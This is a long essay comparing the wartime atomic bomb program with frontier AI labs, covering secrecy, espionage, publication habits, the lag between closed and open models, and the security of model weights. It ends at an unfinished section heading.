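# How commercial AI labs differ from wartime state weapons programs, and what the history of elite scientific groups still teaches

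## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI development

The Manhattan Project was the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Politicians, AI researchers and journalists regularly compare advanced AI development to it. Often they mean only that the stakes are high, or that a government should spend heavily and quickly. Some also argue that because a small group of exceptional scientists determined how soon the bomb arrived, a few hundred researchers must now be determining how soon AI matches or passes human ability. Whether that follows depends on why the wartime scientists were so important, and on how far the same reasons apply to the companies that build AI.

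### The wartime program

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that a neutron could split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process physicists named fission. The news became public in January 1939. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and in enough of the right material the reaction multiplies into an explosion. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw this possibility within about a week.

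It took six and a half years to get from there to a working weapon. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), divides the period into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The years of minor commitment began in October 1939, after Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard had warned President Franklin Roosevelt by letter and the government had set up a Uranium Committee. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Meanwhile, British physicists got ahead on the theory and sent Washington a report, which the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told the physicist Ernest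 Lawrence about the British results, and they pressed officials in Washington to act.

The US committed fully in September 1942, when the Army put one of its officers, Leslie Groves, in charge and the government gave the work a high priority rating for scarce wartime supplies. Ord uses "Manhattan Project" only for the three years that followed and calls the whole effort from 1939 "the US program", which usefully separates the slow part from the fast part.

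Most of the project's work took place at three sites. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, and only the remaining 0.7 percent, uranium-235, could be used in a bomb. The two are chemically identical, so plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had to separate them by tiny physical differences, on an industrial scale. At Hanford in Washington State, nuclear reactors turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that could also be used in a bomb and that chemists could separate from uranium far more easily. Enriched uranium and plutonium are both called fissile material. Scientists designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico, the laboratory that Oppenheimer directed and that most people associate with the project, although it received only about 4 percent of the money.

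Los Alamos needed two bomb designs. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would have begun to react too early in a gun and fizzled, so the laboratory had to crush a ball of it with precisely shaped explosives, a method called implosion. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

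Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan also ran bomb projects during the war, but none finished a weapon before it ended. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment", since five powers attempted the same thing with different people and resources, and made different mistakes. This is one reason the bomb provides better evidence than most famous inventions.

### Frontier AI labs in late 2026

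A frontier AI lab is a company, or part of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using very large quantities of data. It requires so much compute, the processing power of specialised chips, that only rich organisations can afford it.

The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five, together with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gul (2026) is stricter in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, crediting the United States with only three frontier champions and China with a changing group of dozens of strong companies.

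How far behind the Chinese companies are depends on the measure. One popular measure is Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google in the first three places for the third week of November, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in seventh. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot, ranked 22nd, with Alibaba at 26th and Zhipu at 30th. Those ranks exaggerate the gap, because Moonshot's model was 39 points below the leader, which under the standard rating formula means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. But the votes measure what users like, and a model can please users without being the most capable.

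### Who draws the comparison, and why

Writers have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that the nuclear comparison has become dominant, and she finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

The Manhattan Project model appears most formally in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress on the security side of trade with China. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI,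 cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's top priority for supplies. The rating is fairly comparable to the priority that Groves's project received in 1942. But the Commission's list of specific actions includes no central laboratory like Los Alamos and no plan to gather the scientists in one place.

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell responded to the Commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They also favoured a national program, but wanted it modelled on Apollo, the public and civilian effort to reach the Moon. They argued that secrecy would make the public lose trust in AI, and that trying to restrict the knowledge would probably fail because it had been spreading around the world since 2017.

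Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI development to the Manhattan Project in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, now a national laboratory. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, in remarks that the Nashville broadcaster WPLN reported under that title, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman joined Wright, and more than a thousand scientists spent the day trying out commercial AI models. The department also intended to promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, largely to run AI. The White House has since linked its Genesis Mission, a federal AI program, to the Manhattan Project, as the historian Adam Tooze noted in a column for Caixin (2026).

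Unlike these officials, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a claim about small groups of scientists. His *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with a remark by the historian Spencer Weart, who traced the whole apparatus of nuclear arms back to "a few people sitting at laboratory benches". Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take the lead in building AGI between late 2026 and 2028. The leading labs would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core research team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location.

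Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies. He thought a superintelligent system (one much smarter than any human) would be too powerful to leave to a chief executive, and should answer to an elected government and its chain of command. He also argued that competing firms would cut corners on safety, and that only a state could defend the data centers and enforce rules against the spread of the technology. He did not insist on literal nationalisation, and suggested that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

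The period Aschenbrenner named has only just begun, so the forecast could still come true, but so far events have gone another way. The accord of September 2026 left the companies separate and asked them to police themselves. Basu reads it as Washington making industry self-regulation its official response to a run of safety failures. Aschenbrenner also assumed that a few hundred people are the part of the enterprise worth guarding, and that could be right even if nobody ever moves them to a secure site.

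### The conditions behind the inference

A few hundred people had a large influence on the speed of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 at its peak. This was partly because of their talent, but also because their position was unusual in five ways. The inference from the bomb to AI relies on all five.

1. Knowledge was restricted. The program kept its key results inside, so anyone who wanted to carry on the work without its scientists had to rediscover them. Where results are public, the field can continue without the people who found them.
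2. One organisation held the people. When rival employers each have a strong team, the loss of one team hurts its employer while the others carry on.
3. Few others could replace them. Ord thinks that no country could have gained many more elite scientists between the discovery of fission and the end of the war. Where universities and companies train substitutes quickly, a departure costs much less.
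4. Only a state could make the material. A physicist with a perfect design and no Oak Ridge or Hanford had nothing to put in the bomb, so outsiders with the right ideas were no threat to the group's lead.
5. One authority set the goal and paid for it. The scientists' effort went into a single product on a single timetable, and they did not have to win customers or investors on the way.

"Setting the pace" can mean putting one company ahead of its competitors or making the technology as a whole arrive sooner. A brilliant team can do the first without the second if competitors would have got there a few months later. In the Manhattan Project the two were nearly the same, because the project was, for practical purposes, the whole field. They can differ when several companies are at the frontier, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project is meant to tell us about the pace of the whole field.

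A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that blocks a conclusion drawn from one to the other. Many differences between AI and the bomb don't block such conclusions. A bomb destroys a city and an AI model writes software, which matters enormously for how governments should treat them but hardly affects whether a small group controls the speed of the work. Private ownership is a less obvious example. A company can guard a secret as an army does, and if it does, the first condition still holds. Publishing the methods openly would remove that condition, whoever owned the laboratory.

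If AI fails one of the five conditions, the wartime record is no longer good evidence that a small group sets the pace of AI development today. A small group might still set the pace for some other reason, but showing that would require evidence about AI itself.

### Insight and grind

The five conditions describe the group's surroundings, but the nature of the work also matters. Some steps toward the bomb needed what Ord calls "insight", the ability of highly talented individuals to produce sudden progress. Others needed "grind", steady progress that a program can achieve with money and ordinary labour. Ord adds that there is no sharp line between the two.

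The discovery of fission depended almost entirely on insight. Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium atoms since 1934 but believed it was making new, heavier elements, and the world's physicists and chemists took four years to notice the mistake. Implosion also depended largely on insight, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Uranium separation at Oak Ridge mostly took sustained effort once engineers had methods that worked. The bomb required both insight and sustained effort, so its history can be used to argue for the importance of either.

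The claim about a few hundred people is strongest where insight is the bottleneck, and that can change as a field matures. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes the change in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at once. The paper argues that if the United States had put 40 percent of its economy into military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 the problem had split into well-defined tasks. The paper describes such a field as being on a "runway", where a sprint with massive funding can succeed.

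Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI had not reached its runway in 2020. Part of their evidence was that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they thought investors would surely have offered if success were close. That evidence no longer holds. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in a single round, according to Basu. Investors can be wrong about where a runway starts, so this funding does not show whether AI has reached its runway. It does support Levin and Maas's remark that the differences between AI and the bomb "need not remain true forever", though the similarities may not last either.

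### Two assessments of the comparison

The best-known list of differences is now several years old. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, were answering people who wanted a crash program for AI, and they gave five reasons for doubt:

- Physicists had done the hard science before the project started, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence.
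- The bomb was a well-defined problem with an unmistakable test of success, and general AI was neither.
- Refugees from Europe had brought an unusual share of the world's experts to one country, which could direct them to one goal, while AI's experts were spread among profit-seeking firms.
- The level of spending was unprecedented, and no AI project came near it.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work with an urgency that AI lacked.

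They acknowledged one strong similarity: building something that works is only part of success, and its builders may have little say in how others use it.

The point about spending is the most clearly outdated. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in modern money, the same sum that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in one go. Companies have also complicated their point about science by building very capable systems without first settling what intelligence is.

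The implications of these five differences also depend on which conclusion is being tested. Martin and Halina asked whether a government could buy AI with a crash program, and unfinished science makes that less likely. But it supports the claim about small groups, because if the principles are still missing, progress depends on insight, and a few gifted people should matter more than they did at Los Alamos. The scattering of experts among firms, however, directly undermines the second condition. The five differences therefore don't all count against the comparison, and a reader could accept every one of them and still believe that an elite group sets the pace of AI.

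*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) adds a difference that Martin and Halina did not foresee. Tooze argues that political economy separates the present from the Manhattan Project, because private fortunes and borrowed money drive AI, and halting the bomb would not have crashed the stock market. This difference bears on the fifth condition because it concerns who pays and what they want in return.

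Other scholars think the comparison can be useful despite the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies play a much larger part in AI. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy can still help in three ways. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one. It can show what to avoid, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. It also makes bold proposals more respectable, because serious people once discussed handing atomic energy to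 an international body.

This is a good reply, but the way Hatz chose the sample limits it. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so most of the 43 are by people who had already found the comparison worth using. These works show how the comparison can help a careful writer, but they are not evidence of how often it misleads other people.

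The reply also doesn't defend the claim about a few hundred researchers, which infers that a small group sets the pace now because one did then. Hatz's three uses need only a loose resemblance between the two fields, and Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly from one to the other would require a close one. Transferring a cause requires a resemblance at least as close. Ord himself advises reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". Readers can learn from such an account what to look for, but they still have to check whether it is present in AI development.

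## Wartime secrecy and published AI research

Nuclear physics was an open science when Otto Hahn discovered fission. Hahn published almost immediately, despite misgivings about the Nazi government, and physicists in other countries took up the result within weeks. Secrecy began with Leo Szilard's private worries, well before any government asked for it.

### How nuclear physics closed

Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew about fission, and realised that it might power a bomb. He applied for a patent on the idea, and in 1936 he gave the patent to the British Admiralty because only a government could keep it secret. When the news of fission came out in January 1939, Szilard guessed that Fermi and Joliot-Curie might soon think of the chain reaction too, and decided to ask them both to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him, and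 both men saw the possibility on their own.

Fermi disliked secrecy but withheld his work on the chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold theirs and published two papers in *Nature*, on March 18 and April 22, 1939. The April paper measured how many neutrons each fission released and found enough to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of enormous fission explosions. On the same day, German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately. Ord thinks nobody could have contained the news after the French papers.

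Szilard had more success with two later results, one of which concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split further atoms. Fermi found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists measured graphite themselves and wrongly rejected it, perhaps because their sample was impure. That left them dependent on heavy water, a rare moderator that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The British made the same mistake, but the Americans eventually corrected them.

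Fermi's silence may not be the reason Germany failed to build a reactor. In 1940, Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, and the Germans appear not to have noticed it. Ord thinks the silence probably did force the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he admits that publication might not have helped them.

The other result was the idea of a plutonium bomb. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner wrote a letter to the *Physical Review* explaining how to make a new explosive element out of uranium-238. He sent a copy to Szilard, who was known to worry about such things, and asked whether to keep it secret. Szilard saw that chemical separation would be easier, an advantage that Turner had missed and that Hanford later relied on. Turner agreed to delay publication. This delayed some countries much more than others. German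 physicists had the same idea by July 1940 and British ones by early 1941, but the Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies.

In 1940, Edwin McMillan's group in the United States published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Other physicists protested, but the Soviets didn't find the paper until three years later, when they had learned through espionage why it mattered. Like the graphite result, the paper was publicly available but useful only to people who already knew what to look for.

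The American authorities gradually turned Szilard's informal requests into a system that stopped the publication of key results. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist to object, believed that science had to stay open and stand above national disputes. Foreign scientists could also see that the papers had stopped. According to Ord, the Soviets noticed in 1940. In the best-known case, the physicist Georgii Flerov saw that prominent Americans had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to build a bomb. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, physicists in Germany and Japan noticed the silence too, so the project was secret from the American public but not from America's adversaries.

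### What leaked anyway

The Soviet Union spied on the bomb project far more effectively than any other power. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, noted that his most recent batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. As early as September 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that Lyman Briggs had left in a file. The Soviets therefore had the British results at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly before.

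Several people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, described the implosion bomb to the Soviets in October 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had come over with the British team that August, gave them very detailed documents about its design. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information about the shaped explosives. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money. They found appeals to the good of the world more effective, and it helped that the Soviet Union was then an American ally.

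Ord estimates from this record that key ideas leaked between roughly two months and two years after the breakthrough. He expects that an AI group with security as good as Los Alamos's would leak at a similar rate. The estimate depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. The MAUD report took two months to reach Moscow. But Szilard worked out the best layout for a reactor running on natural uranium in July 1939, Fermi proved that such a reactor worked in December 1942, and the Soviets learned in March 1943 that it was possible. The delay was three months from the proof and nearly four years from the idea. Ord's range seems about right for results that a program has already confirmed, and too short for ideas that only a few people have taken seriously.

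A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route to a bomb in March 1943 instead of in August 1945, when the Americans made it public.

Groves knew that his scientists would scatter after the war and take much of their knowledge with them. He therefore commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, which the government released on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion. By publishing so much, Groves could make clear what was still secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. One sentence in the first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stop a reaction, and officials removed it from the second. The Soviets compared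 the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

The most valuable secret may have been that an atomic bomb could be built at all. Ord compares the decision to start a bomb program to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that spends too little, or spends on something impossible, loses the money and gets no weapon. Once it knows that a bomb is possible, it can spend with confidence. The Soviets expanded their program in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and expanded it again right after Hiroshima. They tested their own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, so even very good information did not let them catch up quickly.

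### What AI companies publish and what they keep

AI research developed almost opposite habits. Researchers usually post papers online without waiting for a journal, and many also release their code. *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert written soon after the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, describes social media accounts that share every important paper as soon as it appears. A rival company is very unlikely to overlook an AI paper as important as the neptunium paper for three years.

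Some companies go further and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This gives away much more than a paper does, because the user gets the finished product. But the parameters are just a long list of numbers, which doesn't show what data the company used, how it arrived at its training method, or which experiments failed.

Leading AI labs now withhold some technical details and delay some papers. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Also in 2023, Lambert wrote that Google was absorbing many researchers' projects into its Gemini models. He compared the loss of Google DeepMind's papers from AI conferences to losing MIT and Stanford. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo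 on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

The broadest measure of openness, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, also shows a decline. It scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which adopted new criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI in 2025. But its researchers also concluded that transparency had declined.

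Internal results are also becoming a source of friction. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a friend at Anthropic who cited inside information and expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel complained that outsiders can't tell whether the friend was right, and he thought that if people at the company really believed the prediction, they should publish the evidence.

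### From o1 to R1

Two models from 2024 and 2025 indicate roughly how long a withheld method stays exclusive. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI published charts showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

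Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, together with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. In the central experiment, DeepSeek gave an existing model mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. It rewarded correct answers in the right format and gave the model no worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The released R1, which was also trained on some example solutions and went through further rounds of training, scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1.

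On one reading, o1 showed that reasoning models could work, roughly as Hiroshima showed that the bomb could. A competitor could then invest in the approach without fear of a dead end. However, I can't conclude from the dates that reinventing the whole method took four months.

 DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, months before o1 appeared, so it was already well along the same road.

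AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts OpenAI's suggestion that DeepSeek had built R1 by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek later wrote that its training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included those answers deliberately. If OpenAI was right, R1 arrived quickly partly because DeepSeek had access to o1 or related models, and a follower without such access would have taken longer.

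More systematic measurements also put the lag in months. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a combined index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. Because the methods differed, the lag may not have narrowed as much as these figures suggest. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind.

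Lambert had heard a comparable figure for individual ideas. People in closed labs were trying to track how long their techniques took to reach the open community, and the estimate for most was between zero and 18 months. This figure is second-hand and three years old, but it is close to Ord's range for the bomb, even though nobody had to smuggle out the AI techniques.

### Know-how that papers leave out

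Someone who has read every published paper on large models would still struggle to train one. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. People learn it by doing the work, often alongside someone who already knows how. In the classic study of this, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser.

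Engineers have many occasions to use this kind of skill in a large training project. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, during which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers have to detect such faults quickly, restart without losing much work, and decide whether a strange dip in the results comes from a broken chip, bad data or a mistake in the method. They also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold up at full scale. A paper can report these decisions but rarely conveys how the engineers knew what to do.

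Even a company that tries to be helpful may withhold part of its work. DeepSeek released neither R1's training data nor its full training code, and within days the company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct the missing pieces. Lambert points out that when many groups published, readers could trust a method after several of them had reported similar results, but with fewer groups publishing, one vague sentence in a big lab's paper can misdirect a lot of money.

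The bomb depended on tacit knowledge too. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still did not test a weapon until 1952, although shortages of money and plutonium explain much of the delay. Tacit knowledge is probably the best reason to think that restricted knowledge still protects the leading AI labs, because experienced people remain valuable even after research is published. But several companies have trained frontier models, so no single group has this knowledge to itself, and it spreads when researchers change jobs.

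### Theft from AI labs

The Soviets still had to make plutonium after stealing documents about the atomic bomb, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. The files may be terabytes in size, but an article in AI Frontiers notes that copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The article also describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devised for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the best-resourced state spying operations, which can involve a thousand people or more.

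Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that such security would not require a new Los Alamos, since most staff don't need to read the full weights of a frontier model. Deployment is harder to secure. A state can threaten people with a bomb while revealing little about its design, but an AI company makes money by letting millions of people query its model. Nevo knew of no reliable way to stop a determined customer from extracting some of what the model contains.

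The two best-known recent prosecutions involve material less valuable than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that the pages described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, and that Ding began taking them while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. In August the judge threw out seven counts of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the seven counts of trade-secret theft stand. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After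 IP Theft Trial* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a listening device in a conference room at the company's headquarters that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court filing in which prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors had not charged the engineer with foreign espionage, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted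 in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that a court later released the engineer on bond.

Neither case comes close to what Fuchs and Hall did, and prosecutors have not shown in either one that a rival's model arrived any sooner as a result. That is weak reassurance, because American intelligence also missed most of the spying at Los Alamos while it was going on. Ord guesses that design secrets are harder to keep in a peacetime company than in a wartime army laboratory, and the bomb project's record gives little reason to disagree.

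### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The clearest recent case of AI companies behaving like the wartime physicists involves a discovery by their models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected.

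Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies have restricted access to their December research on cryptography, and Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Anthropic was much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which explained two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that is in use, so the change may reflect the danger of these particular results more than a general turn to secrecy.

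On December 2, federal agencies gave two different accounts of the danger. Three of them, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice of its own, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner whom the companies cited in their statement, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

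The wartime history supports Goldwasser on this point. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all saw that a chain reaction might be possible within about a week of each other, so keeping any one of them quiet would have achieved little. Two companies have now separately found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. The announcement also gives them a reason to try. It confirms that AI can find flaws in cryptography people rely on, and it narrows where to look by clearing the post-quantum standards. The companies had little choice, because they could hardly persuade everyone to replace their encryption without saying that something was wrong with it. Withholding the methods can still give defenders time, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

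### How much of the difference remains

Frontier AI research is now much less open than its reputation suggests. That reputation fits the field of about 2019 better than the companies of 2026. The leading labs conceal their training methods and data, and in December they withheld a scientific discovery after consulting the government. The contrast with the Manhattan Project has mostly disappeared on the narrow question of whether the leading labs publish their best work.

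The remaining difference is how long the secrets last. Much AI knowledge is already public, competitors can study released models directly, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Even with excellent spies, the Soviets needed four years to catch up with the American bomb. If one AI lab lost its best researchers, the rest of the field would still have nearly everything those researchers had worked out up to some point in the past year or so, though it might lack the skill to use all of it.

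The measured lag could be misleading in either direction. It compares released models, and the cryptography findings show that the leading labs also have unreleased ones, so their real lead may be longer. But companies that release open weights often have less compute, and some of their lag reflects a shortage of chips rather than ideas.

A more serious problem with inferring too much from a short lag is that a follower may be three months behind either because it could have made the same discoveries itself or because it is good at copying. If it could have made them itself, the leading group hardly affects the pace of the field. But if it relies on distillation and on other people's proofs of feasibility, it would slow down if the leader did, so the leader may matter a great deal. R1 fits either explanation. Short-lived secrets therefore weaken the first of the five conditions considerably,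 but they don't show who would make the next discovery if the present leaders stopped.

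## One national program and many competing companies

Whether others could carry on without the leaders depends on who else is doing the same work and how far behind they are. In 1943, no other group in the United States was working on an atomic bomb, and the other countries that wanted one were years behind.

### Five national programs

Germany and Britain took the bomb seriously before the United States did. Ord rates Germany's political commitment as moderate by 1939 and Britain's by 1940, when the Uranium Committee still ran the American work. Japan reached a similar level in 1941 and soon had about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union set up an official program in 1939 but gave it much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941. Even when work picked up again in 1943, the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

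Only the United States made more than a moderate commitment during the war. Its program spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the previous three.

Each of the five countries had one main effort, though some were divided. Japan's army and navy ran separate projects, and German research groups competed with each other for uranium and heavy water. Neither country had enough material for even one good program, so the rivalry mostly split up the little they had.

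### Rival methods under one owner

Groves had enough money to avoid choosing between methods. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of separating uranium would work, so the Americans tried all the main ones at once. They also developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium bomb in case one failed. When either bomb fell behind schedule, the project could move more resources to it. Ord thinks this is partly why two different weapons were ready within three days of each other.

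At first each separation method had to go all the way from natural uranium to bomb material. Late in the war the project's leaders realised that the methods were efficient at different levels of enrichment, and they joined the Oak Ridge plants in a line:

1. The thermal diffusion plant held a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter uranium-235 drifted toward the heat. This raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to a little under 0.9. The method could never have reached bomb grade, but it was efficient for the first step.
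2. The gaseous diffusion plant pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Lighter molecules got through slightly more often, and after many repetitions the share rose to several percent or more.
3. In the electromagnetic plant, magnets bent streams of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curved more tightly, so collectors could catch them separately. This was the most expensive method for a given amount of enrichment, but it still worked well at high purity, so it finished the job.

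Most of the effort in enrichment comes at the beginning, when nearly all the material is the wrong isotope. The project got much more out of its most expensive equipment by feeding the electromagnetic plant uranium that the other two plants had already enriched.

Separate companies could have done this by trading with each other, but they might not have recognized its value soon enough. A firm that owned only a thermal diffusion plant couldn't have made a bomb with it. Groves could use the plant as a first stage because the project also owned the other two.

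However, the US Navy, not the Manhattan Project, had developed thermal diffusion, in a separate effort aimed mainly at powering submarines. Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to it only in 1944. The best example of what a single owner could do therefore relied on another method that people outside the project had kept developing.

### How close the leading AI labs are

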